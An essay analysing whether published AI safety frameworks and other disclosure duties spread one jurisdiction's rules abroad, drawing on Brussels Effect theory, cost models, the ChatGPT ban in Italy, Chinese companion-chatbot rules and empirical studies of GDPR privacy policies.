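# Do published AI safety frameworks carry one jurisdiction's transparency rules to all the others?

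## What non-divisibility means and why a web page might have it

AI transparency laws require developers of advanced AI systems to publish how they test those systems and what they do about the dangers. Such a law binds firms in one jurisdiction, but anyone in the world can read the web page a firm publishes to comply with it. If a company in San Francisco posts a document because California requires it, an official in Paris and a researcher in Seoul can read it the same day, even though the company didn't write it for them. How much of California's rule reaches France and South Korea with the page?

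A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models, such as the risk that a model gives real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. It covers the developer's leading models in general and commits the company, with varying firmness, to tests and precautions. A model card, which many developers call a system card, describes a single model's uses, tests and safeguards. Developers began publishing both voluntarily, but since 1 January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework.

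If publishing on the web inherently extends a transparency rule to other jurisdictions, one strict legislature could determine what the whole world learns about advanced AI. Legal scholars have a theory of when strict rules spread across borders, but they developed it to explain rules on chemicals, mergers and flights.

### Bradford's five conditions

The theory began with California, which has a large market and a preference for strict consumer and environmental rules. Manufacturers must meet those rules to sell there, and because one production process usually costs less than two, they have a reason to apply the Californian standard to everything they make. Political scientists named this the California Effect. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia, extended the idea to world trade. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that the European Union turns its own standards into global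 ones through market forces, without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), she condensed the argument to five conditions, all of which must hold.

Market size comes first, since firms adapt only where they would lose a lot by staying away. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in vehicles barely affected American car makers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese makers, which had a strong presence there, adapted. The jurisdiction also needs what Bradford calls regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them, if necessary by shutting them out of the market. Stringency matters because a firm that follows the strictest rule usually satisfies the laxer ones too. The rules must also aim at inelastic targets, meaning ones that cannot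 move away. Product standards meet this condition because European consumers will not move abroad to avoid them, but a tax on financial transactions can drive trading to another financial centre.

A jurisdiction with these advantages can make foreign firms obey its rules for what they sell there. Whether the firms obey them anywhere else depends on the remaining condition, non-divisibility, which means that a firm cannot, or cannot cheaply, follow different standards in different markets. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her 2020 book on the subject, Bradford (2021) said that this condition "does the most analytical work", because it explains why some companies follow one rule worldwide while others take advantage of lax rules where they find them.

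Bradford distinguishes three kinds of non-divisibility. It is legal when the law does not let a firm split its conduct by market. In 2001 the European Commission prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American and the American authorities had cleared the deal, but two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Non-divisibility is technical when a firm cannot practicably separate its operations by market. Her example is the EU's emissions trading scheme as it applied to foreign airlines. A flight from San Francisco to London produced about nine per cent of its emissions in EU airspace, but the airline needed permits for the whole journey. Non-divisibility is economic when a firm could separate its operations but would give up the savings of large-scale production. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its products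 would comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever they were sold.

These kinds overlap. An airline could in principle land on an Atlantic island to shorten the leg that counts, but the flight would be slower and fewer people would book it. The kinds also change over time, since a firm that cannot separate its markets today has a reason to find a way to do so. In the interview, Bradford added reputation to the list, because some firms want a single global brand or do not want customers elsewhere to think their interests matter less than those of Europeans.

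The effect fails where companies can treat countries differently at little cost. Employers easily keep different wages and working hours in different countries, and film distributors gave DVDs regional codes to keep release dates, content and prices apart. DVDs were information products that were cheap to copy, but distributors still divided them by region because it was profitable, so low copying costs alone do not make a product non-divisible.

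A jurisdiction's rule spreads de facto when firms follow it elsewhere even though no law there requires it, and de jure when other governments adopt a similar rule as law. According to Bradford, de facto spread can lead to de jure spread because exporters that have already paid to meet the strict standard often lobby their home governments to impose it on domestic competitors.

### One version or several

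Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates the theory as two business decisions. It discusses the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, not the final law, but the reasoning is general. A firm that faces a new rule first decides whether to stay in the regulated market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere (non-differentiation) or different versions in different jurisdictions (differentiation). De facto spread occurs only if the firm stays and sells the compliant version elsewhere too.

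The choice between one version and several turns on profits outside the regulated market. A firm that stays has to pay the fixed costs of compliance, such as a redesign, whichever way it goes, so those costs drop out. Selling the compliant version elsewhere brings in revenue *R*c and costs *V*, the expense of extending compliance to the additional customers. Selling another version brings in *R*n, from which the firm must subtract *D*, the cost of having two versions at all. One version wins when

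*R*c − *V* > *R*n − *D*

Here *D* combines several costs that Siegmann and Anderljung treat separately: running a second production process, working out which law applies to each customer, producing documentation that the firm cannot reuse, and complying with any rules other jurisdictions have. Duplication costs the most when a rule forces "early forking", their term for a split near the start of development, such as using different training data. A change to the user interface splits the product late in development and costs little.

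In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs $2 a user, the regulated market has 50 million of a firm's 500 million users worldwide, and a separate version for that market costs $20 million to build and maintain. Giving everyone the safeguard costs 500 million × $2, or $1 billion. Confining it to the regulated market costs 50 million × $2 plus the $20 million, or $120 million. If customers elsewhere pay the same for either version, the firm saves $880 million by confining the safeguard, so the rule doesn't spread to other markets. Giving everyone the safeguard would be more profitable if the separate version cost more than $900 million, if the safeguard cost less than about 4.4 cents a user, or if customers elsewhere would pay about $1.96 more for a product that included it.

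On the same figures, a firm that can offer a separate version gains by staying in the regulated market if it earns more than $2.40 a user there before the cost of the rule. If law or technology ruled out a separate version, the firm would have to spend the whole $1 billion to keep 50 million users, and would stay only if it earned more than $20 a user. Non-divisibility therefore makes the firms that stay apply one standard in every market, but it also gives more firms a reason to leave.

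Siegmann and Anderljung applied the comparison to disclosure as well. The proposed AI Act required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot. A company can do that with a line of text shown only to visitors with European internet addresses. Both *V* and *D* are close to zero, so the outcome depends on whether customers elsewhere see the notice as a sign of honesty or find the chatbot less satisfying because of it. They concluded that such duties would probably have only a very weak de facto effect unless customers came to see the notice as a sign of quality. A duty to disclose can therefore be as easy to confine to one jurisdiction as any product feature.

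### When the product is a document

Unlike a chatbot notice, a safety framework contains information people may want for its own sake, and unlike a safeguard, it costs almost nothing to provide to more users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a framework costs $3 million in staff time to research, write and check. The five-hundred-millionth reader adds almost nothing to that cost, but a second, less detailed version for readers outside California, and a way to keep the two audiences apart, might cost another $500,000.

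| Invented case | One version for all | Separate version for the regulated market | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard at $2 a user | $1 billion | $120 million | Separate version |
| Safeguard at 2 cents a user | $10 million | $21 million | One version |
| Published safety framework | $3 million | $3.5 million | One version |

Trying to keep the audiences apart would also tend to fail. A company can block a web page by internet address, just as it can hide a chatbot notice from visitors outside Europe, but one Californian can copy the page and send it to anybody. The closest case among the goods Bradford discusses is genetically modified crops. American farmers could in principle grow some varieties for Europe and others for home, but pollen drifts between fields, and the usual ways of harvesting and transporting crops mix the varieties. Some farmers gave up trying to separate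 them and grew only the modified varieties that the EU had approved, wherever they planned to sell them.

A leaked framework would do another kind of damage, because readers abroad would learn that the company had withheld from them what it told Californians. Siegmann and Anderljung observe that customers criticise companies for keeping one standard in Europe and a lower one elsewhere. They think AI companies are especially exposed to this criticism, because the press is eager for such stories and technology workers are ready to protest against their own employers.

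In Bradford's terms, a public web page is non-divisible mainly for economic and reputational reasons. The technical obstacle is only partial, because blocking readers by location works until somebody copies the text. Legal non-divisibility barely applies, because a company can post two versions of a document, whereas it cannot complete a merger in one jurisdiction and not in another.

The table omits the harm a company may suffer from what the page reveals. A description of its defences may help an attacker, and an account of its methods may help a competitor. Confining the page to one market would hardly reduce this harm, because an attacker needs only one copy. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that the disclosure rules in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, could spread de facto so long as companies did not have to reveal anything especially harmful to themselves. If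 Google had to release its search model in full, people could exploit it to push their own sites up the results, and Google might have to keep separate algorithms for Europe and the rest of the world.

A company that wants to protect sensitive information can also leave it out of the public text or give it to a regulator in confidence. Non-divisibility is a property of text that is already published, so it doesn't limit what the company chooses to publish in the first place.

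### Text, content, conduct and enforcement

Saying that California's rule has spread could mean that the text, its content, the company's conduct, or the power to enforce has spread. Evidence that one has spread is not evidence that the others have.

The text spreads if people elsewhere can read it, which requires the page to be public, unblocked and in a language that they or their software can understand. Most web pages meet these conditions. The readers in Paris and Seoul show only that the text spreads. The strong claim, that disclosure duties carry one jurisdiction's transparency rules to all the others, is true only if the content spreads too. For the rules to protect anyone abroad, the conduct must also spread.

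Content spreads if California's rule leads a company to include something it would otherwise have left out, and the passage appears in the version everybody sees. Showing this requires comparing the document with what the company published before, or with the documents of companies outside the rule's reach, because developers wrote frameworks before any law required them and might have added the passage anyway. Where several jurisdictions have rules, a single document may include what each of them requires. Bradford expected something similar for goods when two countries are each stricter on a different dimension. A firm that cannot segment its markets may then end up with a standard stricter than either regulator required.

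Conduct spreads if the company follows its framework in places where no law requires it to. The cost calculation from the $2 safeguard example applies here too, because following a framework has costs that publishing it does not. Some measures are carried out once per model. Testing for dangerous capabilities before release, for example, covers South Korea as well as California if both get the same model. Other measures cost more as the number of users grows. Siegmann and Anderljung point to content moderation, for which Facebook employed between 15,000 and 35,000 people according to one report from 2021, and they expected human oversight and monitoring after release to bring some costs of this type. Unless the framework specifies where such measures apply, a company could carry them out in one market and cut back in others without changing the published text.

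The wording of a law can also fail to serve its purpose. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) expect other countries to use the AI Act as a model, and they consider this dangerous. The Act relies on the methods of product-safety law, which suit measurable hazards better than fundamental rights, so countries that copy its wording may also copy its weak protection of the values behind it. Legislatures imitating a statute are quite different from a person reading a company's framework, but the argument is still a reason to check behaviour separately from wording.

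Enforcement spreads if someone outside California can penalise a breach. A researcher in Seoul who finds that the company has broken its published promises can write about it, but a Korean authority can fine the company only if a Korean law applies, either a transparency statute or a more general one against misleading statements, and if it has some means of making the company pay. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold discuss a similar limit in *AI regulation*, using the example of Google Books. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then made the service available in Europe, whose copyright rules did not cover scanning done elsewhere. They consider this easier to do with intangible products, which cost little to reproduce and which one person can use without leaving less for the next. A framework can reach readers everywhere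 for the same reasons, but that reach gives the readers' governments no power over the company that wrote it.

Governments can try to gain that power by extending their laws to acts abroad, as American and European competition authorities did when they began to pursue foreign cartels that raised domestic prices. Rules can also spread de jure, when other governments adopt them. Siegmann and Anderljung identify four channels for this. A government may copy a rule because it expects the rule to work, adopt it through international bodies and negotiations, respond to lobbying by firms that already comply, or give way to trade conditions and economic pressure. They say lobbying is a common channel for American and Californian regulation, but they found only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, for which researchers had demonstrated it.

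Similar laws in several countries would not prove that any of these channels caused them. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that AI regulation will have a single leader. He argues that because the technology is so uncertain, governments are more likely to watch one another's results and copy selectively, each keeping its own priorities. Lancieri and colleagues are more pessimistic about cooperation. They predict fragmentation with occasional periods of cooperation, because governments have too much at stake to accept foreign rules. On either view, a framework on a public website has some use to foreign governments even where California's rule has no force, because an official in Paris or Seoul can study what companies promised under Californian law before drafting her own rules.

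## Product features that firms change country by country

Anyone who reads a safety framework can pass it on, but most AI rules concern what a product does for its user, and companies often change that in only one country. After a 2018 revision of the rules on driver-assistance systems, Tesla reduced the functions of its Autopilot software in the EU and left its cars elsewhere unchanged, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. Tesla made the change through a software update, so it didn't have to build a different car for Europe.

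### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT and began investigating suspected breaches of privacy rules. Its American developer, OpenAI, took the chatbot offline in Italy and restored access several weeks later, on 28 April (Cyprus Mail, 2023). To restore access, OpenAI had to change both what it told people and what it let them do.

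Some of OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT applied much more widely than others. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), the ChatGPT website had a page telling both users and non-users which personal data OpenAI used to train its models, and visitors could now read about data processing before they registered. The firm also mentions a welcome screen made for ChatGPT's return to Italy. ThePrint reported that OpenAI would verify the ages of new users in Italy and give users in the European Union a form to object to the use of their personal data in training.

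OpenAI extended its explanations more widely than the age check or the objection form. ANSA (2023) quotes the Garante as noting that OpenAI had provided additional information to Europeans and "in some cases, also non-European users". OpenAI introduced the age check and the objection form, which restricted whom it could sign up and what data it could train on, only in jurisdictions whose rules called for them.

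The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI in November 2024. The judgment of the Court of Rome (2026) lists the alleged breaches, including shortcomings in the privacy policy, the lack of age checks and the failure to show a legal basis for training on personal data. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole order. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction alone and did not examine the alleged breaches. The Garante had obtained changes to the product within weeks, but three years later the annulment left it without a penalty.

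### Companion characters in China, 2026

Some chatbots play a lasting character, such as a romantic partner or, in China, a deceased relative (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for services that imitate a human personality and sustain an emotional interaction with the user. The rules forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must file a safety assessment before it launches such a service or adds such features to an existing one, and also when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

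The largest companies dropped customisable characters from their general-purpose assistants. In early July, Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) reported that Alibaba would remove them from Qwen and ByteDance would remove them from Doubao. Tencent had already removed them from Yuanbao. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* observes that all three companies kept the ordinary assistant features. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its smaller app for companion chat, which China's new rules also cover.

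These rules gave the companies no reason to change anything abroad. Article 2, as translated in the law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), limits them to services for the public within China. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to offshore providers, because they do not mention foreign companies, while China's broader regulation of generative AI expressly covers them.

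ByteDance also already had separate apps for Chinese and overseas users. Its overseas assistant, Dola, began in 2023 as Cici, mainly for emerging markets such as the Philippines, Indonesia and Latin America. Pandaily's *ByteDance's Overseas AI Assistant Dola Surpasses 10 Million Daily Active Users* (2025) describes Dola's original design as very close to Doubao's. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that the Shanghai start-up MiniMax had also split its companion app, into Talkie for foreign users and Xingye for Chinese ones. A company with two apps can delete a feature from one without working out where each user lives. ByteDance could therefore keep or drop custom characters abroad, whatever it did with Doubao.

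Siegmann and Anderljung had expected this pattern. They argued that a company that already sells different versions of a product in two markets will tend to keep doing so when a new rule is introduced. They also argued that Chinese rules would seldom spread de facto, because companies often make products specifically for China.

Much of the harm from the shutdowns fell on users. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* reports that ByteDance let users read their old conversations until 15 October, while Alibaba cut off access at shutdown. Neither company offered a way to move a character's accumulated memory to another product. In 2024 ByteDance counted more than 8 million user-built agents on Doubao, but it hasn't said how many people still used one as a companion. One student told Bloomberg that she had exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages with a Doubao boyfriend.

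The rules set small fines, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. But regulators can order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must check the provider's filings before they list the app. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May and Maoxiang about 3.9 million in June, so ByteDance had good reason to keep Doubao, its main product, free of a feature that might lead to such an order.

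### Notices inside the product

A company can confine a transparency duty to one market in the same way. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, a law firm's summary, lists both as transparency laws. SB 53 makes large developers publish a document, while SB 243 makes the operator of a companion chatbot tell users clearly that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

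SB 243 also requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours. The Chinese rules require providers to tell every user that they are dealing with AI, and set the interval for reminders at two hours. Just Security takes the two-hour reminder to apply to users of all ages, whereas Latham & Watkins tie it to signs of excessive dependence. On the broader reading, an adult who chats for six hours without stopping would get three reminders in Shanghai and possibly none in Los Angeles.

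A company could put all its users on the Chinese schedule or set a different interval for each location, and neither would take much engineering. To vary the interval, it has to know where its users are. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that a good-faith check, such as looking at the user's IP address or offering the compliant version in a European app store, would usually be enough. If regulators punished mistakes severely, companies would have to pay for more accurate checks, and a single version for everyone would become more attractive.

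A notice that a chatbot isn't human reaches users in other countries only if the company decides to show it there. Somebody in California can send a friend in Seoul a screenshot of the notice, but the friend's own chatbot still won't display one. In the terms used for frameworks, the duty to show a notice concerns conduct, so copying the notice doesn't extend it to other users as copying a framework extends it to other readers.

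California's SB 942 requires covered providers to embed a hidden disclosure in the content their AI systems generate. A provider might add the disclosure only for customers in California, but it can remain in an image that someone posts in another country.

### Forecasts for chatbot notices

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required chatbots to tell users they were talking to an AI. Showing this notice worldwide would be as cheap for firms as showing it only in Europe, so Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast on how customers would react. They saw only a modest chance that the notice would spread beyond Europe.

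California's Bot Disclosure Act of 2018 required some companies to identify bots to Californian consumers, and it covered websites with more than ten million American visitors a month. Some commentators expected companies to identify bots to users outside California too. An evaluation of whether they did might have settled whether firms extend one jurisdiction's disclosure rules to others, but nobody had published one when Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in 2022.

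Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, doubted that the AI Act would have much global influence overall, but he was more confident than Siegmann and Anderljung that its chatbot notices would spread outside the EU. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, he argued that adding a notice is a trivial technical change, so companies would be unlikely to build a separate chatbot for Europeans or exclude them to avoid it. He expected most websites to show the notice to all visitors, but thought smartphone apps might be an exception because companies already publish many of them in national versions.

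Engler compares showing everyone a notice with running a separate chatbot, but a company could more cheaply run one chatbot everywhere and show the notice only to visitors with European internet addresses. His best evidence is that many websites around the world adopted EU-style requests for consent to cookies, although they too could have shown these only to Europeans. This suggests that companies sometimes treat all users alike even when separating them would be cheap. It doesn't show how often they do so, and the Chinese apps fit his exception for national versions.

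### Engler and Anderljung on the larger duties

Engler's doubts about the AI Act's reach mainly concerned its heavier requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses job applicants. These requirements include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and he expected them to affect international platforms most. LinkedIn, for example, can't easily separate a European model from the rest because its recommendations draw on data from a worldwide network of users. A firm that builds hiring software for individual employers can easily keep its European model separate.

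He expanded on this in *Policy Debate* (2022), a transcript of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's discussion with him and Markus Anderljung. Hiring-software companies often build a new model for each job posting, and the models may already differ by language and local employment law. Such a company might keep the same records everywhere because that is simpler, but it would be less willing to pay for risk management and human oversight where no regulator was checking.

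Anderljung stressed that splitting a product into separate versions early in development is expensive, as when a model has to be retrained from scratch, whereas adjusting the filter that blocks certain outputs is cheap. He also thought it mattered whether a product already varied between markets. For example, a rule on Uber's ride-assignment software is more likely to spread if Uber uses one system in many markets than if it already has several. He suggested that he and Engler might agree on all the details and differ only in how they summarized them.

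Engler and Anderljung both considered how deep a change went and whether the product already varied by country, but they leaned differently on some cases. Siegmann and Anderljung accepted Engler's point about LinkedIn for requirements that reach into the underlying model, but thought a platform could add human oversight or an output filter in the EU alone. For medical devices, Anderljung expected manufacturers to apply EU requirements worldwide. Engler agreed that separate versions would be costly, but pointed out that American manufacturers, whose largest export market is the EU, help shape European standards. He questioned whether the EU was setting the rules by itself, and called this partly a matter of definition.

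Anderljung also warned that lawmakers can make it easier or harder for companies to sell different versions of a product in different countries. If the EU required models to be trained solely on European data, companies would have to build separate models for Europe and might never offer them elsewhere. In 2025 Crum still considered it too soon to test the Act's worldwide effect empirically, because much of the Act had not yet been implemented.

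### Keeping a model out of a market

A company can also avoid a rule by not offering the product where the rule applies. Engler thought companies were unlikely to do this over chatbot notices, because withdrawing a product is expensive and one line of text would satisfy the duty. Withdrawal makes more sense when compliance would require retraining or when, as in Italy, a regulator has banned the product until the company changes it.

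Companies can prohibit some uses of a product as well as withhold the product itself. In 2022, OpenAI's guidelines for its language model GPT-3 prohibited applications that helped decide who was eligible for credit, employment or housing. The proposed AI Act would have classed such uses as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that such prohibitions could weaken the Act's influence abroad, because a company that forbids the regulated use has less reason to make its model compliant. A draft that the French government proposed in May 2022, while it chaired the EU Council, would have exempted general-purpose systems whose instructions explicitly excluded high-risk uses, unless the provider had good reason to expect misuse.

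People can read what a company publishes about a model even in places where the company doesn't offer it. Suppose a developer releases a model in the United States but not in the EU. It avoids the EU duties that depend on offering that model there, but people in Paris can still read the framework and model card it posts in California and learn how it tested a model they can't use. European law gives the developer no reason to add anything to the model card, but it may affect the framework, which covers the developer's leading models in general. If the developer offers other models in the EU, it may have to meet European requirements for those, and what it writes to do so may also cover the withheld model.

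## Online privacy policies: an earlier test of the same idea

California required companies to post privacy policies online long before it asked AI developers for safety frameworks. Its Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, in force since July 2004, requires commercial websites to post a policy describing what personal data the site collects and what its operator does with them. Anyone can read these policies, and companies now write them to comply with several laws at once. Researchers have compared thousands of them from before and after a major European law.

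### One policy for every visitor

The Act, as printed in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), covers any operator of a commercial website or online service that collects personally identifiable information about Californians who use it. The duty depends on where the visitors live, so an online shop in Ohio with customers in Los Angeles has to "conspicuously post" a policy. An operator breaks this rule only if it fails to post one within 30 days of being told that it should.

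The policy must list the categories of information the operator collects and the categories of third parties it may share that information with. It must also give its effective date and explain how the operator announces changes. Later amendments added disclosures about online tracking. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* (2025), an operator must also disclose whether other parties may track a visitor's activities over time and across different websites.

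These are mostly facts about the website, and they are usually as true for a visitor from Oregon as for one from California. The Act required very little that an operator could have offered only to Californians. For example, if a site had a process for reviewing and correcting personal data, the policy had to describe it, but the Act didn't require sites to create one. Writing a second policy for everyone else would have added work without saving the operator anything.

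No US federal law requires all websites to have a privacy policy, yet most have one. Jens Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) attributes this partly to state laws such as California's and partly to outside companies that require a policy from any site that uses their tools. Some firms had policies before California's law. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey from around 2000 in which just over 30 per cent of the Global 500 websites had a privacy policy on their home page. California's law probably helped make privacy policies widespread, but it wasn't the only cause.

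### Clauses for some readers only

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, gives people the right to see the data a business holds about them, to have errors corrected and unneeded data erased, and to take a copy to a competitor. Businesses must explain these rights in their privacy policies, and can be fined up to four per cent of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

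The GDPR covers businesses that operate from the EU, and other businesses so far as they target people there. It generally doesn't cover an American company's dealings with American customers. An American company that also targeted Europeans therefore had to tell them about rights that its other customers would have only if it chose to grant them.

Pinterest listed the new rights in the policy on its American site, but introduced them with the words "If you're an EEA user, you can". (The European Economic Area, or EEA, consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.) A user in Chicago could read about Europeans' right to have their information deleted, but the clause didn't give her that right.

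Airbnb's American privacy policy of April 2018 told all users that they could ask the company to erase their personal information. In January 2019 Airbnb limited the offer: "In certain jurisdictions, you can request to have all your personal information deleted entirely." The new wording doesn't name any jurisdiction, so Airbnb could leave it unchanged when another government created a right to deletion.

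California did so a year later, when its Consumer Privacy Act came into force in January 2020. The statute, as published in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), gives consumers the right to delete their information, to correct it and to know what a business has collected. Its drafters expected businesses to write separate passages for Californians. The text on Justia requires a business to describe these rights in its online privacy policy and in "any California-specific description of consumers' privacy rights", and to update the information at least once every 12 months. The word "any" makes such a description optional. Prighter's *Privacy Policy*, a reprint of one of the Act's regulations, adds that a business with a California-specific description on its website must include its privacy policy in that description.

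In 2003, California required a privacy policy that suited every reader, but by 2020 it was regulating policies with passages that applied only to Californians. The policies were still public, and companies stated in them who had each right.

Other companies did publish different policies for different regions. Until May 2018 Amazon's American, British and German sites had privacy policies with essentially the same information. On 22 May it changed the policies on its European sites but not on its American one. The new text suggests that Amazon stopped tracking emails in the EU. In late April 2018 WhatsApp posted a new policy on its German site, with a long account of users' GDPR rights, but it didn't change its American policy between August 2016 and January 2020. Neither company had to hide its European policy from Americans, since they didn't gain the rights it described by reading it.

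### Longer policies inside and outside the EU

Google and Facebook instead gave users everywhere essentially the same new policy. Bradford and others cited them as evidence that the GDPR had spread de facto. Two companies are too few to show what websites in general did, so researchers studied larger samples.

Linden and colleagues collected 6,278 English-language privacy policies, with one version of each from before the GDPR took effect and one from after. Their EU set contains 3,084 policies from popular websites in EU member states, and their Global set contains 3,592 from popular websites around the world, with 398 policies in both. The average policy grew by 35 per cent in the EU set, from 1,936 words to 2,621, and by 25 per cent in the Global set, from 1,709 to 2,140.

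They also checked the policies against seven requirements from the British data protection regulator's guidance, using software that labels each passage by subject. One requirement was that a policy should tell people they can see their data. After the GDPR, an average of 59.3 per cent of the EU set and 58.2 per cent of the Global set met each requirement. These figures are almost equal, although many policies had already met the requirements before the GDPR and the EU set improved more.

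This evidence that European content had spread may be weaker than it looks, because the software gave a policy credit for any passage that met the requirement, whoever the passage was for. Pinterest's list would have earned credit for a right of access even though Americans didn't get one. Linden and colleagues found that more policies in both sets now had passages for particular audiences, such as children and Europeans. Some of the growth outside the EU may therefore be text that gave European rights only to Europeans. The Global set also includes some European websites, such as the *Times of Malta*, so not all of its sites are beyond the GDPR's reach.

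### Who received the rights

Frankenreiter wanted to learn what privacy terms applied to Americans on American sites. He tracked the policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the United States and belonged to companies outside the EU. The other 336 were leading sites in Germany and the United Kingdom, which was then still an EU member. For the American sites, he made sure to collect the policies shown to visitors in the United States.

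The American policies grew too, by an average of 16.7 per cent between 2 April and 2 July 2018, from 3,405 words to 3,973, while the European policies grew by 59.6 per cent. The American sites varied widely. Of the 357 sites, 133 added no new text and only 66 rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook had.

Differences between the two groups of companies might explain part of that gap, so Frankenreiter also looked at 67 services that had one policy for Americans and another for Europeans. Almost half (33) added noticeably more new text to the European version. This comparison holds the company constant, but it still measures the amount of text rather than the rights the policies give users.

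To measure rights, he used human coders' readings of the privacy policies of 246 of the sites, 150 of them American, as they stood in April and October 2018. The coders checked each policy for nine GDPR requirements, of which seven were rights, such as erasure, and two concerned the legal basis for collecting data. For each requirement, they recorded whether the policy met it for everyone, for EU users only, or not at all. Under this scheme, Airbnb's original offer of deletion counts for both Americans and Europeans, while the later wording counts only for Europeans.

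| Policies read by hand | Users | Average score out of 9, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 96 European sites | European | 6.13 |
| 150 American sites | European | 2.98 |
| 150 American sites | American | 1.23 |

The European sites had averaged only 1.57 in April, so the GDPR evidently had a large effect where it applied. Of the 150 American policies, 52 met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, but only 10 did for Americans. Many American sites made large changes to their policies without giving Americans any additional rights. Judging the GDPR's influence by word counts would therefore overstate how much it helped the people reading those policies.

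Frankenreiter found that 58 of the 150 American policies, or 39 per cent, favoured Europeans in October 2018, and many of the rest offered little to either group. In his abstract, he writes that "most U.S. online services" treat the two groups differently, but his figures show a majority only among the sites that had strengthened their protections since April. In a summary for ProMarket, he described the worldwide policies of Google and Facebook as "outliers, not the norm".

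Another weakness of the study is that a company may not do what its policy promises. Frankenreiter thinks companies usually do, because both American and European authorities can punish those that break their promises. The privacy professionals he interviewed also dismissed the idea that companies quietly extend EU-only rights to everyone else.

### Why some companies gave everyone the same rights

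Some American companies did extend GDPR rights to Americans. Under the theory of non-divisibility, the likely reason is that separating their users cost too much. Frankenreiter tested this on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. If the cost of separation mattered most, sites with a larger share of European visitors should have been more likely to treat everyone alike, because they had fewer other users to treat differently. Large sites should have been less likely to do so, because they could spread the fixed cost of a second system over more users.

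Neither prediction held. The share of European visitors made no significant difference to whether a site adopted a single standard, and larger sites were more likely to adopt one. He estimated that an e-commerce site with 10 per cent of its users in the EU had a 23.5 per cent chance of doing so if it received 22 million visits a month, and a 40.2 per cent chance if it received 113 million. For a dating or adult site with 22 million monthly visits, the estimate was 80.6 per cent. These figures are rough because the sample had only 70 sites. Still, dating sites have customers who care a lot about discretion, and no obvious technical difficulty in telling Americans from Europeans.

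Frankenreiter suggests that such sites used the stricter standard to win users' trust, and that the largest companies may also have hoped to persuade American politicians that a new privacy law was unnecessary. These motives resemble the reputational ones that Bradford added to her list, but they are less durable than a technical obstacle. Airbnb's deletion clause, for example, lasted nine months, and a company that can easily separate its users may start doing so when the stricter standard becomes more expensive or customers lose interest.

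Even a single policy didn't guarantee equal treatment. When Facebook announced its worldwide changes in April 2018, it promised to use facial recognition only for people who had turned it on. European users did have to turn it on, but according to an American government complaint, the feature was on by default for many users in the United States. The complaint was part of a case that an American agency brought under American law, and that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019. Although the GDPR had influenced Facebook's promises, European regulators had no role in enforcing them for Americans. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook had also moved its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American company, which some commentators thought was meant to keep European regulators away from those users' complaints.

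Both studies end in 2019, before California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect, so they don't show whether companies treat Californians differently from other Americans under the Act. Frankenreiter thought many businesses might find it worthwhile to separate those groups too, although he acknowledged that telling customers apart by state could be harder than by country.

### How a safety framework differs

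A company handles deletion requests one person at a time. It can check where somebody lives before granting or refusing a request, so it can apply a clause limited to Europeans. But most of a safety framework concerns the development of a model, and limiting a pre-release test to Californians would make no sense when every market gets the same model.

Frankenreiter found a similar boundary within privacy law, between users' rights and website design. Companies wrote rights such as deletion into their policies, where he could count them, and could easily restrict them to certain users. He expected design changes to be harder to confine, and he cites evidence that sites everywhere relied less on outside service providers after the GDPR took effect, even in situations the law didn't cover. His study of policy texts would have missed that change. Pre-release testing is more like a design change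 than a right of deletion, so privacy policies probably make it look easier than it is for companies to vary the conduct described in frameworks by jurisdiction.

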